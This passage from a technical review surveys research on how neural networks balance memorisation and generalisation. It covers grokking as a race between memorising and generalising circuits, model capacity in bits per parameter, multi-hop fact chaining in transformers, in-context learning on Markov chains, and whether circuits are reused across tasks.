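The evidence for the race is good, though less exact than the formula suggests. Across the ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed and the size at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than the crossing size. With *p* = 113, all ten runs at 138,000 parameters already had a delay.

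Random labels probably make memorisation look slower than it is on the division problems. The random datasets also have random inputs, so they may be harder to fit even with the same number of bits. Song and Ye also scored training accuracy with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Scoring without it made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. However, their averages leave out runs that never finished, which lowers the longest times.

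Their definition of grokking is also broad, because a network size counts if all ten runs have a delay, even of a single pass. For each size they retested on different hardware, the shortest delay was at most 16 passes. Each pass contained about a dozen weight updates, so even a 16-pass delay is far shorter than the thousands of updates in Nanda and colleagues' experiment.

### A prediction about larger datasets

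A larger prime gives the network more answers to store, so a larger network is needed to memorise them quickly. But larger networks also generalise sooner, so the range of sizes in which memorisation is faster than generalisation should shrink as the prime grows. Using separate fits to the primes up to 139, Song and Ye calculated that the range would disappear near *p* = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that point, there should be no network size at which every run groks.

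They found no such size at 197 or 199. The boundary was not sharp, as five network sizes still grokked in every run at 173, 181 or 191. Some grokking also remained above the boundary. At 197, one network size had a delay in eight of its ten runs.

A further test at 197 supports the theory more strongly. If there is too much data for memorisation to outcompete generalisation, removing some of it should bring grokking back, and it did. Consistent grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs used for training instead of 50%, and at about 107,000 with 25%.

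The method needs new measurements whenever the training set-up changes. When Song and Ye varied the number of layers, they could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues had already varied the amount of data in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) and found a similar sequence. With too little data, one-layer transformers only memorised. Near a critical amount, they memorised first and generalised later, and with much more data they did both at once. Varma and colleagues also predict a critical amount, based on whether the memorising or the generalising circuit is more efficient.

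Zhu and colleagues found the pattern in transformers trained on modular addition and on classifying film and business reviews by sentiment. For the film reviews, test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to about 87%. As they added data, the shift to generalisation was more gradual on reviews than on arithmetic, and larger models needed more data to generalise well. However, they produced the delay deliberately, by making the initial weights ten times larger than usual and using weak weight decay. The experiment shows that grokking can happen in text classification, but gives little reason to expect it in ordinary training.

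### Why the capacity figures differ

Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter is less than a quarter of the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found. They adapted the same method, so the gap probably comes from how they trained the networks and what they counted:

- Morris and colleagues asked their models to predict long random sequences and counted the information in all 64 tokens. Song and Ye counted only one label per example, worth about 7 bits, although the network also had to tell the inputs apart.
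- Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which both make arbitrary answers harder to store.
- Their training was shorter, with at most about 95,000 updates to the weights, compared with a million.
- Their capacity measurements used networks of about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, all smaller than the smallest that Morris and colleagues trained.

Capacity in bits per parameter therefore describes a model together with its training method. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with another method. Values of *f* from different studies are not directly comparable. For example, the training answers of Nanda and colleagues' network would fill 15% of its capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter, but about 3% at 3.6 bits.

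### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Unlike modular arithmetic, language requires both rules and stored facts. A model can use a rule to turn "jump" into "jumped", but it has to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) studies this combination in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

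Each input in their model is a long list of random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, which gives +1 if a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive and −1 if it is negative. The remaining labels, a fraction ε of the total, are set by coin flip, and these are the "facts". The learner isn't told which examples follow the rule, and it has to both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts it has seen.

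A linear learner can adjust only one weighted sum. If this sum matches the rule exactly, the learner gets half the facts wrong, because their labels are coin flips unrelated to the rule. Changing the sum to fit the facts makes the learner worse at the rule. Regularisation controls the balance between the two errors, but no setting makes both small.

A learner with many more parameters can avoid this conflict. Farné and colleagues analysed networks that turn each input into a very large number of fixed random features and train only the weights on those features. The behaviour of such a network depends on how similar two inputs are in terms of the features. In the simplest version, the similarity is

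*K*(ρ) = μ₁² ρ + μ⋆² ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs, and μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. For two unrelated inputs of 10,000 numbers each, ρ is typically about 0.01, and ρ² is only 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, both are 1. The squared term is therefore close to zero except when the network sees the same example again. The network can use that term to correct its answer for one stored example with very little effect on others, while the first term combines evidence from all the examples and learns the rule.

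The best balance depends on the number of facts. For networks trained with squared error, it is

μ₁/μ⋆ = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

This ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and falls to about 0.44 when half are, which leaves more of the network's capacity for storage. At the best ratio, the network recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any network of this kind can. In one case with 10% facts, it got 20.8% of new inputs wrong, against a theoretical minimum of 20.1%. A linear learner could match the 20.8%, but only with regularisation that made it forget many of the facts.

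These networks learn the rule slowly. With a large amount of data, quadrupling the number of examples halves their error. The best possible method would cut the error to a quarter, but it would not recall the facts.

The theory assumes fixed features, but real networks learn theirs. Farné and colleagues therefore also trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs, and added 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels as the facts to memorise. At the setting that worked best for cats and dogs, the model with random features failed to recall a substantial share of the car labels. The model with features learned by a four-layer network recalled all of them at its own best setting. The experiment does not show whether the number of layers was responsible.

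Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* describes mathematically when a transformer with learned features can store facts exactly and still apply the rule as well as possible. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* reports experiments on modular arithmetic with many wrong training labels. Larger networks tended to generalise better, although they memorised the wrong labels faster than the right ones. The networks formed a structure that could generalise, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed its effect on their answers.

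These results suggest that a model can generalise even when it has spare capacity. The networks in Farné and colleagues' theory can fit any set of labels and still learn the rule. Models also generalise with spare capacity in Song and Ye's middle regime and in ordinary grokking. A shortage of capacity may still encourage a language model to find general patterns, as Morris and colleagues suggest.

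### From random labels to text

Large language models cannot memorise all their training text. This is the most secure conclusion about them, and it holds whichever capacity figure is right. Suppose each token of Llama-3-8B's training text contained just one bit of information that could not be predicted from general knowledge of language. The total would be 15 trillion bits, about 520 times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 2,400 times at 0.785.

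An exact value of *f* is much harder to obtain for text, because in Morris and colleagues' method the amount of information to store depends on the reference model. Even an exact value would describe only the training text as a whole, which might contain very few examples of one skill and millions of another. A language model could then memorise the examples of the first skill and learn a rule for the second.

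Dataset size has broadly the same effect in models of text. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text by repeatedly revising a whole sequence instead of predicting one token after another. They replaced some of the tokens in a sequence with random ones and checked whether the model restored the originals. Models trained on little data restored training sequences almost perfectly but failed on new ones. As the training set grew, the two success rates converged until they were equal. A larger model needed considerably more data to reach that point, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

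Larger language models need not generalise worse in practice. If Llama-3-8B's training text exceeds its capacity hundreds of times over, the same text would also far exceed the capacity of a model ten times as large.

Song and Ye's race is harder to apply to text. They measured both times in passes over a fixed dataset, and even at *f* = 0.1 memorisation took about 37 passes, whereas a large language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times. They leave measuring these times on natural text to future work, and describe it as a major project.

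## Does the mix of the training data matter more than its amount?

The ratio of data to capacity measures data in bits, regardless of what those bits describe. Two datasets of equal size can differ in how often they combine the same facts, or in how many different tasks they contain. In small transformers, these differences can determine whether a model generalises at all.

### Questions that need two facts

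Suppose a model learns that Anna's teacher is Ben and that Ben's sister is Clara. It should then be able to complete "Anna's teacher's sister is ..." with "Clara". This is a two-hop question, and Ben, who links the two facts, is the bridge. Here the model has to give the answer immediately, without first writing "Ben", so any intermediate step must happen inside the model.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied such questions in an invented world. (This is a different team from the one that traced the Mary-and-John circuit.) They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 basic facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. They also trained it on two-hop questions, but kept 5% of the basic facts out of every question. This allowed two tests:

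- *New combinations of familiar facts.* Training leaves out "Anna's teacher's sister", but it includes other questions that use each half, such as "Anna's teacher's neighbour" and "George's boss's sister", where George's boss is also Ben.
- *Facts never used in a chain.* The model learns that David's teacher is Emma and that Emma's sister is Fay, but no training question uses either fact. The test asks for David's teacher's sister.

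With 7.2 training questions for every basic fact available for chaining, the model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it got at most 9.2% of the new combinations right. It approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking, with facts instead of sums. It got nothing right on facts never used in a chain, even after 2 million steps.

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used patching together with the logit lens, which converts a model's activity at a middle layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They found a two-stage circuit. The layers up to layer 5 look up Anna's teacher and hold "Ben" at the position of the word "teacher". Later layers then combine "Ben" with "sister" to look up "Clara".

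When grokking began, "Ben" could already be decoded at that position with the logit lens, but patching showed that this information had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly during grokking. Before then, the model was probably recalling most answers as single items, linking "Anna, teacher, sister" directly to "Clara".

### Ratio or size?

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by the efficiency of the two circuits, as Varma and colleagues did for arithmetic. A model that memorises has to store every basic fact and every training question. The two-stage circuit needs the basic facts in its lower layers, plus a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that appear as second hops. The second copy can contain at most 38,000 facts, however many questions there are. For 2,000 entities, this gives:

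| Training questions per basic fact | Share of all possible questions | Items to store when memorising | Items to store with the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% | 177,000 | at most 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 314,000 | at most 78,000 |
| 18 | 95% | 724,000 | at most 78,000 |

A higher ratio of questions to facts gives the circuit a greater advantage, and the model did generalise faster at higher ratios. At 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data, so generalisation was hardly delayed at all.

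Raising the ratio also enlarges the dataset, so Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities. Doubling the entities doubles the number of items for both circuits, which leaves their relative efficiency unchanged. The gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same. They conclude that a critical data distribution, not a critical data size, determines whether a model groks.

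However, they measured that gap in passes over the data. A dataset twice as large takes twice as many steps per pass, so generalisation still takes about twice as much computation. The result also conflicts less with Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size than it first appears to. Modular addition has a fixed table of sums, so adding training sums always raises the share of the table used for training. In an invented world, researchers can add entities and keep the training share fixed.

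The second column of the table points to a complication. Each entity has about 19 facts available for chaining, so there are about 19 possible questions per basic fact, and a ratio of 18 covers nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues' experiments therefore don't show whether what matters is the ratio itself or the share of possible questions covered.

Tests with longer chains of facts separate the effect of the mix from that of the amount. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small GPT-2 model on chains of two, three and four facts, using the same basic facts each time. In their larger dataset, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on new questions. Three-hop accuracy was 4.9% with 100,000 questions and 94.6% with 200,000. Four-hop accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million questions and 100% with 2 million.

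Since the basic facts stayed the same, the number of questions per fact had to rise about a hundredfold between two hops and four. The share of possible questions that was enough fell from 50% to 12.5% on these figures, because the number of possible questions rose even more, from 40,000 to 16 million. Neither the number of questions per fact nor the share of possible questions has one threshold that holds for every task.

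The model needed most of the extra data because relations can be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model learned the task from the original 20,000 questions. Those questions still chained four facts, but they had only 400 combinations of relations, the same number as the two-hop task.

A high ratio does not by itself make generalisation fast, either. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a model only on two-hop questions, with no basic facts, which makes the ratio infinite. The model still learned to answer new combinations, but considerably later than one that also saw the basic facts. The ratio is therefore a useful summary of Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in general what matters is what each training example teaches the model.

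### Why chaining fails where comparison succeeds

The two-stage circuit explains why the model could not name David's teacher's sister. The lower layers identify David's teacher as Emma. The upper layers must then look up Emma's sister, Fay, but the model has stored that fact only in its lower layers, because no training question used it as a second hop. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so the upper layers cannot use what the lower ones have stored.

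Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, but the model can look them up at the same time. Suppose it has learned that David is 40 and Emma is 35, but has never compared either of them with anyone. The lower layers find David's age at the position of "David" and Emma's at the position of "Emma". The upper layers then only have to compare the numbers, so one copy of each fact is enough. When Wang and colleagues trained transformers on such comparisons, the models again grokked, but this time they also succeeded with facts that had not appeared in any training comparison.

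Ye and colleagues tested this account on individual facts. When they removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions, the model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts second, even if it had seen them in the first position. However, the model could eventually use a fact it had never seen in a chain as the first hop, provided the second hop was familiar. This ability came late in training and required most of the other facts to appear in chains. It emerged when 80% of them did, but not at 50% or 30%.

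If separate storage is the obstacle, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should remove it. Wang and colleagues tried this, and their model slowly learned to chain facts that it had only seen alone. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more thoroughly with a block of four layers that can run several times in a row. When the block ran once, the model never learned to chain such facts. It learned after about 7,000 passes over the data when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the block run twice, could find the bridge but not complete the second hop, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

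The same contrast appears with real facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used questions based on Wikipedia, where they found only about one inferred fact for every two basic ones. They used a language model to generate more of both, some of them false, until there were 8 inferred facts per basic fact for comparisons and 6.25 for chains. A small GPT-2 model trained on the enlarged data got 96% of comparisons right when it had never seen the facts compared, up from 59% with the original data. On chains of facts it had never seen chained, it got 7% right, up from 3%, although it got 93% right on new combinations of familiar facts.

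This supports the distinction between comparing and chaining, but is weaker evidence about the ratio. For comparisons, Abramov and colleagues increased the total number of facts from 180 to 9,000, so the amount of data rose along with the ratio.

### Does grokking give a model a new way of reasoning?

The long delay before generalisation can look like the time a model needs to discover how to reason. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute this. They trained transformers with shared weights in an invented world like Wang and colleagues', again keeping 2,000 facts out of the two-hop questions. They then changed how those reserved facts appeared in training:

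| How training used the reserved facts | What happened on questions that chain them |
|---|---|
| Only on their own | The model fitted its training data at about 100,000 steps, began to find the bridge reliably over the next 200,000, and gave stable correct answers only after a million. |
| Also in chains with familiar facts, in both positions | Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer went through the bridge. |
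| Also in chains with familiar facts, but only in the second position | Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the correct answers did not go through a correctly identified bridge. |

The second model formed the same path as the first without the long wait. He and colleagues argue that models form this path early for familiar facts, and that grokking then gradually connects the remaining memorised facts to it. On this view, sparse training data causes the delay, and better coverage can replace most of the extra training. The third model's accuracy curve looked like grokking even though the circuit had not formed, so late success does not prove that a model has the circuit.

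He and colleagues then taught the trained models 2,000 new facts, while continuing to train them on some old facts and questions. Immediately after learning that Anna's dentist is Ben, for example, a model with the circuit could often identify Ben and answer a question about the dentist's sister. But suppose Ben is Anna's teacher, and the new fact is that Ben's dentist is Hugo. The model could not use this fact to name Anna's teacher's dentist, even when it correctly identified Ben. To do so, it needed either another long period of training or many more questions that used the new facts. The model that had learned quickly from fuller data transferred its circuit just as well as the one that had grokked, while the third model learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

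The failure on second hops is surprising, because these models share weights between layers and could in principle use a fact at either stage. A likely reason is that the model learned the new fact with the word "Ben" at the start of a question, and "Ben" has a different internal form when it is an intermediate result. Ye and colleagues found that the internal forms of a bridge reached by different routes became more alike as a model began to generalise. The two forms of "Ben" may also need to become more alike before the circuit can use the new fact on second hops.

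These results count against the idea that grokking teaches a model a general rule for chaining facts, since a person who understood the rule could apply it to a new fact in either position. But grokking does change how the model works internally. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformers, the bridge had almost no effect on the answer before grokking and a strong effect afterwards, even for familiar facts. Kohli and colleagues' model, a transformer with shared weights, at first answered its training questions without a reliably readable bridge. The bridge became readable when the model started to answer new combinations of familiar facts, and the model succeeded with facts it had never seen chained only much later. The argument made by He and colleagues applies best to that last stage.

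Their method also leaves some doubt about when the path forms. They identified the path with the logit lens, which shows whether researchers can read the bridge but not whether the model uses it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge 92% of the time for familiar facts while their model was still only memorising. The transfer tests are better evidence, because the model without a readable bridge also behaved differently on new facts.

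### Many tasks instead of many facts

The number of different tasks in the training data similarly influences in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. In a study of regression, where a model fits a function to example points, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) linked this ability to the diversity of pretraining tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind such an effect. They used a task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024).

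The task uses Markov chains, random processes where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of probabilities for ten symbols, so B might usually follow A in one chain but rarely in another. The researchers draw *K* chains before training and generate all the training sequences from them. A two-layer transformer predicts each next symbol in a sequence without being told which chain produced it.

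Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. The simplest strategy is to count symbols: A is the most common, so the model gives A the highest probability. All the networks learned roughly this first. There are two better strategies:

- *Work out the pattern from the sequence.* So far, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so B is the better guess. The circuit for this is an induction head that averages over every earlier match. The first attention layer records which symbol came before each position, and the second finds the positions that follow an A. This works on any chain, including one the model has never met.
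- *Recognise the chain.* The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a list of numbers, and the second attention layer averages these into a summary of the whole sequence. The last MLP block uses the summary to retrieve the probabilities for that chain from the model's weights. This needs fewer symbols to predict well, but works only for chains in the training set.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the second circuit by patching. When they copied the summary from one chain's sequence into the run for another chain's sequence, the model predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

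They call it memorisation when the model recognises a chain, although the model has not stored any sequences. It can predict new sequences from the chains it has learned, so it would do well on fresh text from the same sources. Only a test on new chains would show that it has not learned the general method.

The number of chains decides which circuit wins, with two thresholds:

| Number of chains | What the model does |
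|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Learns to recognise the training chains and never forms the general circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms the general circuit first, then changes to recognising chains if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | Forms the general circuit and should keep it |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly each circuit forms. Recognition takes longer to learn when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same number of steps regardless. Once one circuit predicts better, the model relies on it more, and the other receives a weaker training signal. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model uses. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different starting weights, some formed the induction head, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

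Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how fast each circuit was learned. When they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP block the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already found that the memorising and generalising circuits are largely independent, so limited capacity to memorise need not be the cause of generalisation. Song and Ye timed a similar race in modular arithmetic, although here the speed depends on the number of tasks.

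The upper threshold seems to depend on the model's capacity. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP block cut the corresponding threshold to a tenth. The figure of 7,000 applies only to this small transformer and is extrapolated from how long models kept the general circuit before they began to memorise. A different estimate from the same experiments is about 5,000.

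Between the two thresholds, the model generalises first, then gets worse on new chains with longer training, because recognising the training chains gives a lower training loss. This order is the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, by contrast, both circuits can fit the training answers.

People may also respond to this kind of diversity. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. Both groups responded very similarly to changes in how varied or repetitive the examples were.

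### What a single figure for the amount of data leaves out

Wang and colleagues' main training set had about 314,000 items, describing 2,000 entities with 7.2 two-hop questions per basic fact. The same number of items could describe about 870 entities with 18 questions per fact. If dataset size matters as little as their experiments suggest, a model trained on the first set would generalise only long after fitting the data, while one trained on the second would generalise almost as soon as it had fitted the data. Similarly, if a million sequences came from 50 Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' model would learn only to recognise those chains, but if they came from 10,000, it would learn the general method.

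Tokens per parameter has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how many different tasks the tokens cover or which facts they combine. The ratio of inferred to basic facts can also mislead when it is averaged over a whole dataset. Abramov and colleagues define it separately for each relation, since the training data might contain enough chains for a model to generalise about birthplaces but too few for employers. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest an even finer breakdown, by single facts and their positions in a chain. In ordinary text, well-known people appear in many combinations of facts and obscure people in few, so a language model might be able to chain facts about well-known people but only recite facts about obscure ones. Ye and colleagues caution that large language models have far richer knowledge than the small models in their experiments and probably combine it differently.

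## Do language models use the same circuits for different tasks?

A small transformer that has learned to chain facts can use its circuit on new questions of the same kind. The idea that language models build reusable circuits is usually more ambitious: one circuit should serve tasks as different as completing a sentence and answering a question about colours. Researchers who look for this can mean three things by "reuse":

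- *The same parts.* Two tasks depend on the same heads, MLP blocks or neurons.
- *The same function.* Some part of the model does the same job in both tasks, such as copying a word from the prompt. It need not be the same part each time.
- *The same algorithm.* The model goes through the same steps to reach both answers.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. A head that copies words could serve many otherwise unrelated tasks, and a model could carry out the same steps twice with two separate sets of heads.

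### From names to coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the Mary-and-John task with one about colours. In the colour task, the model is given a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them, such as the pencil. They used GPT-2 medium and confirmed that its circuit for the Mary-and-John task is much the same as the one researchers first found in a smaller related model.

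In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads first detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy the answer to the output last. The step in between differs. With names, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. With colours, "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads to the object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

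Not all tasks overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues also traced how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17..." with a later year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the names circuit, and 4 were in the colours circuit. For naming capital cities, the overlap was 4 of 16 components, and all four were mover heads.

On the colours task, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore made three inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

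The researchers had to set which colours the heads treated as wrong, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the model could have solved the task by itself. The effect on the later mover heads is more informative, because they attended less to the wrong colours, just as they do to the repeated name in the other task. This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads have the same function with colours as with names. The evidence for a shared algorithm is more mixed, because without this intervention the model uses a different middle step for each task.

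The two tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, in both tasks, several of the important heads in GPT-2 XL copied words. This preliminary check covered only the last step of the circuit, but it suggests that a model can use different heads to perform the same function in different tasks.

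### One adder for numbers and variables

The best evidence for a shared algorithm comes from a much smaller model. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. Some sums contained only numbers, and others contained one or two variables whose values the model had to look up.

The training data left out about 30% of all pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The model still got 99.4% of the missing sums right. The variables a and b never came first in a sum during training, but the model got 99.6% of sums right when they did.

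It handles a sum with variables in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the equals sign picks up the two items to add.
2. In the second layer, a modified induction head matches the variable names and fetches their numbers to the equals sign.
3. The MLP block adds the two numbers, using waves like those that Nanda and colleagues found.

When the sum contains plain numbers, attention fetches them directly and the third step is the same. The activity that reaches the MLP block is almost identical for "3 + 4" and for "b + 4" when b is 3. Exoo and colleagues isolated the adder by giving the MLP block only the signals for two numbers. The block produced the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

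This is reuse in all three senses, at least for the addition step. Reuse was more likely because the model has only one MLP block, though the model could still have used different neurons for the two kinds of sum. The detailed analysis covers only one training run.

The model learned to add plain numbers first, and could do so almost perfectly while it was still learning to look up variables. The later skill therefore used an existing adder. The model needed to train on at least a quarter of all number pairs to generalise to the rest, and it mastered sums of two variables only when these were at least a fifth as common in the training data as sums of plain numbers.

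### Strings and verbs

If circuits are modular, combining two of them might produce a third skill. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in a transformer with about 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. They found a circuit of neurons for each of ten operations, including *repeat* (write the string twice), *reverse*, and *echo* (write the last symbol twice). Neither the repeat nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but with the neurons of both switched on, the model got 78% of echo problems right.

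The result suggests, but does not show, that echo is made of repeating and reversing. The full model can already perform echo, so switching on more of its neurons may just restore enough of that ability. Other combinations worked less well; swap and reverse together reached only 33% on *shift*, which moves the first symbol to the end.

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.20–0.30. This index is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1. The largest circuit contained 39% of the neurons. Two random circuits of that size would score about 0.24, and smaller ones would score less. The scores of 0.36–0.42 among the circuits for reverse, swap and shift are more convincing evidence of shared parts.

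There is better evidence that models share circuits between languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose verb endings in 29 languages. In Spanish, for instance, *yo* (I) takes *hablo* and *ella* (she) takes *habla*. To map the important attention heads for each language, they took six models from five families and patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another.

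The maps for the 24 languages in which verbs change with the subject resembled each other much more than they resembled the maps for the four languages in which the tested verbs do not change. English falls in between, since its verbs differ only with third person singular subjects ("she speaks"). With these subjects, its map was closer to the maps for the 24 languages.

The shift within English is especially useful evidence because the language and the model stay the same and only the need for an ending changes. The shift would have no obvious explanation if the shared heads merely handled prompts in general. Heads that mattered in two languages also divided their attention in much the same way, with an average similarity of about 0.93. However, that score is a coarse measure of function because it reduces a head's behaviour to three numbers: its attention to the pronoun, the verb and everything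 else.

Gidi and colleagues tested one grammatical task in many languages, using fixed prompts that the models answered correctly. Their results support the view that the circuits for different languages share some parts, and probably some functions. They did not examine the MLP blocks, which may contribute much to the choice of ending.

### Parts that every task needs

Two tasks may share parts because the model needs those parts for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

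For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of every component and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit then consists of all components that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. Three measures follow:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of parts − accuracy without the task's circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

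specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The random set in the second formula is a control. Removing any large set of parts will do some damage, so Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing the same number of parts from outside it, in the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Suppose a model gets 90% of its sums right when intact, 80% without the random set and 20% without the addition circuit. The necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67. Removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points. If removing another task's circuit lowers it by 69 points on average, to 21%, the specificity gap is only 1 point, and the circuit would be necessary for addition but not specific to it.

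They repeated the whole analysis with individual MLP neurons as the parts. With edge attribution patching, their main method of finding circuits, the results were:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples of a task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Necessity (average) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between two tasks' circuits | 0.56 on average | close to zero for most pairs |

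Language models use mostly the same attention heads and MLP blocks across examples of a task. But removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference between the two effects was at most 2.7 points in each of the five models, and it stayed small when Li and Subramani replaced each removed part's output with an average instead of zero.

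MLP blocks probably explain most of the overlap between circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has 24 components, and nearly all of them are MLP blocks, whatever the task. Circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contain more attention heads and overlap less, with an overlap of about 0.4 compared with 0.8 in Gemma. But each still includes more than half of its model's MLP blocks, and removing that many would harm performance on almost any task.

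The same fact weakens the random control. When a circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to form a matching set. The random sets may therefore have done too little damage, which would make the circuits look more necessary than they are. This problem does not affect the specificity gap, which compares circuits with each other.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including those by Merullo and colleagues and by Mondorf and colleagues, did not separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This criticism applies less to Merullo and colleagues' main result, because the 78% overlap they report counts only attention heads, while the overlap in Li and Subramani's circuits is largely between MLP blocks. The low overlap with the year-completion task also suggests that not every task needs the heads shared by the name and colour tasks.

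Some general-purpose parts may still have a recognisable function. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six task circuits. One of those heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the Mary-and-John sentences, so it seems to attend to whatever the current task depends on. Only addition had a clearly separate set of components. When the components found only in the addition circuit were removed, the models lost an average of 95% of their accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

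### Why the choice of parts and method matters

The results for neurons are almost the opposite. Removing a task's neuron circuit harms that task much more than removing another task's circuit does, but a typical example shares only 3.9% of its circuit with the task as a whole. The few neurons that recur may also have little to do with finding the answer, since removing them left accuracy unchanged on the Mary-and-John task.

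Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B using features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to pick out. Removing the features that recurred across Mary-and-John sentences again did no harm, but removing each sentence's own most important features made the right name much less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one sentence to the next. A circuit can therefore be consistent because the prompts look alike, even if the model does not use it to choose the answer.

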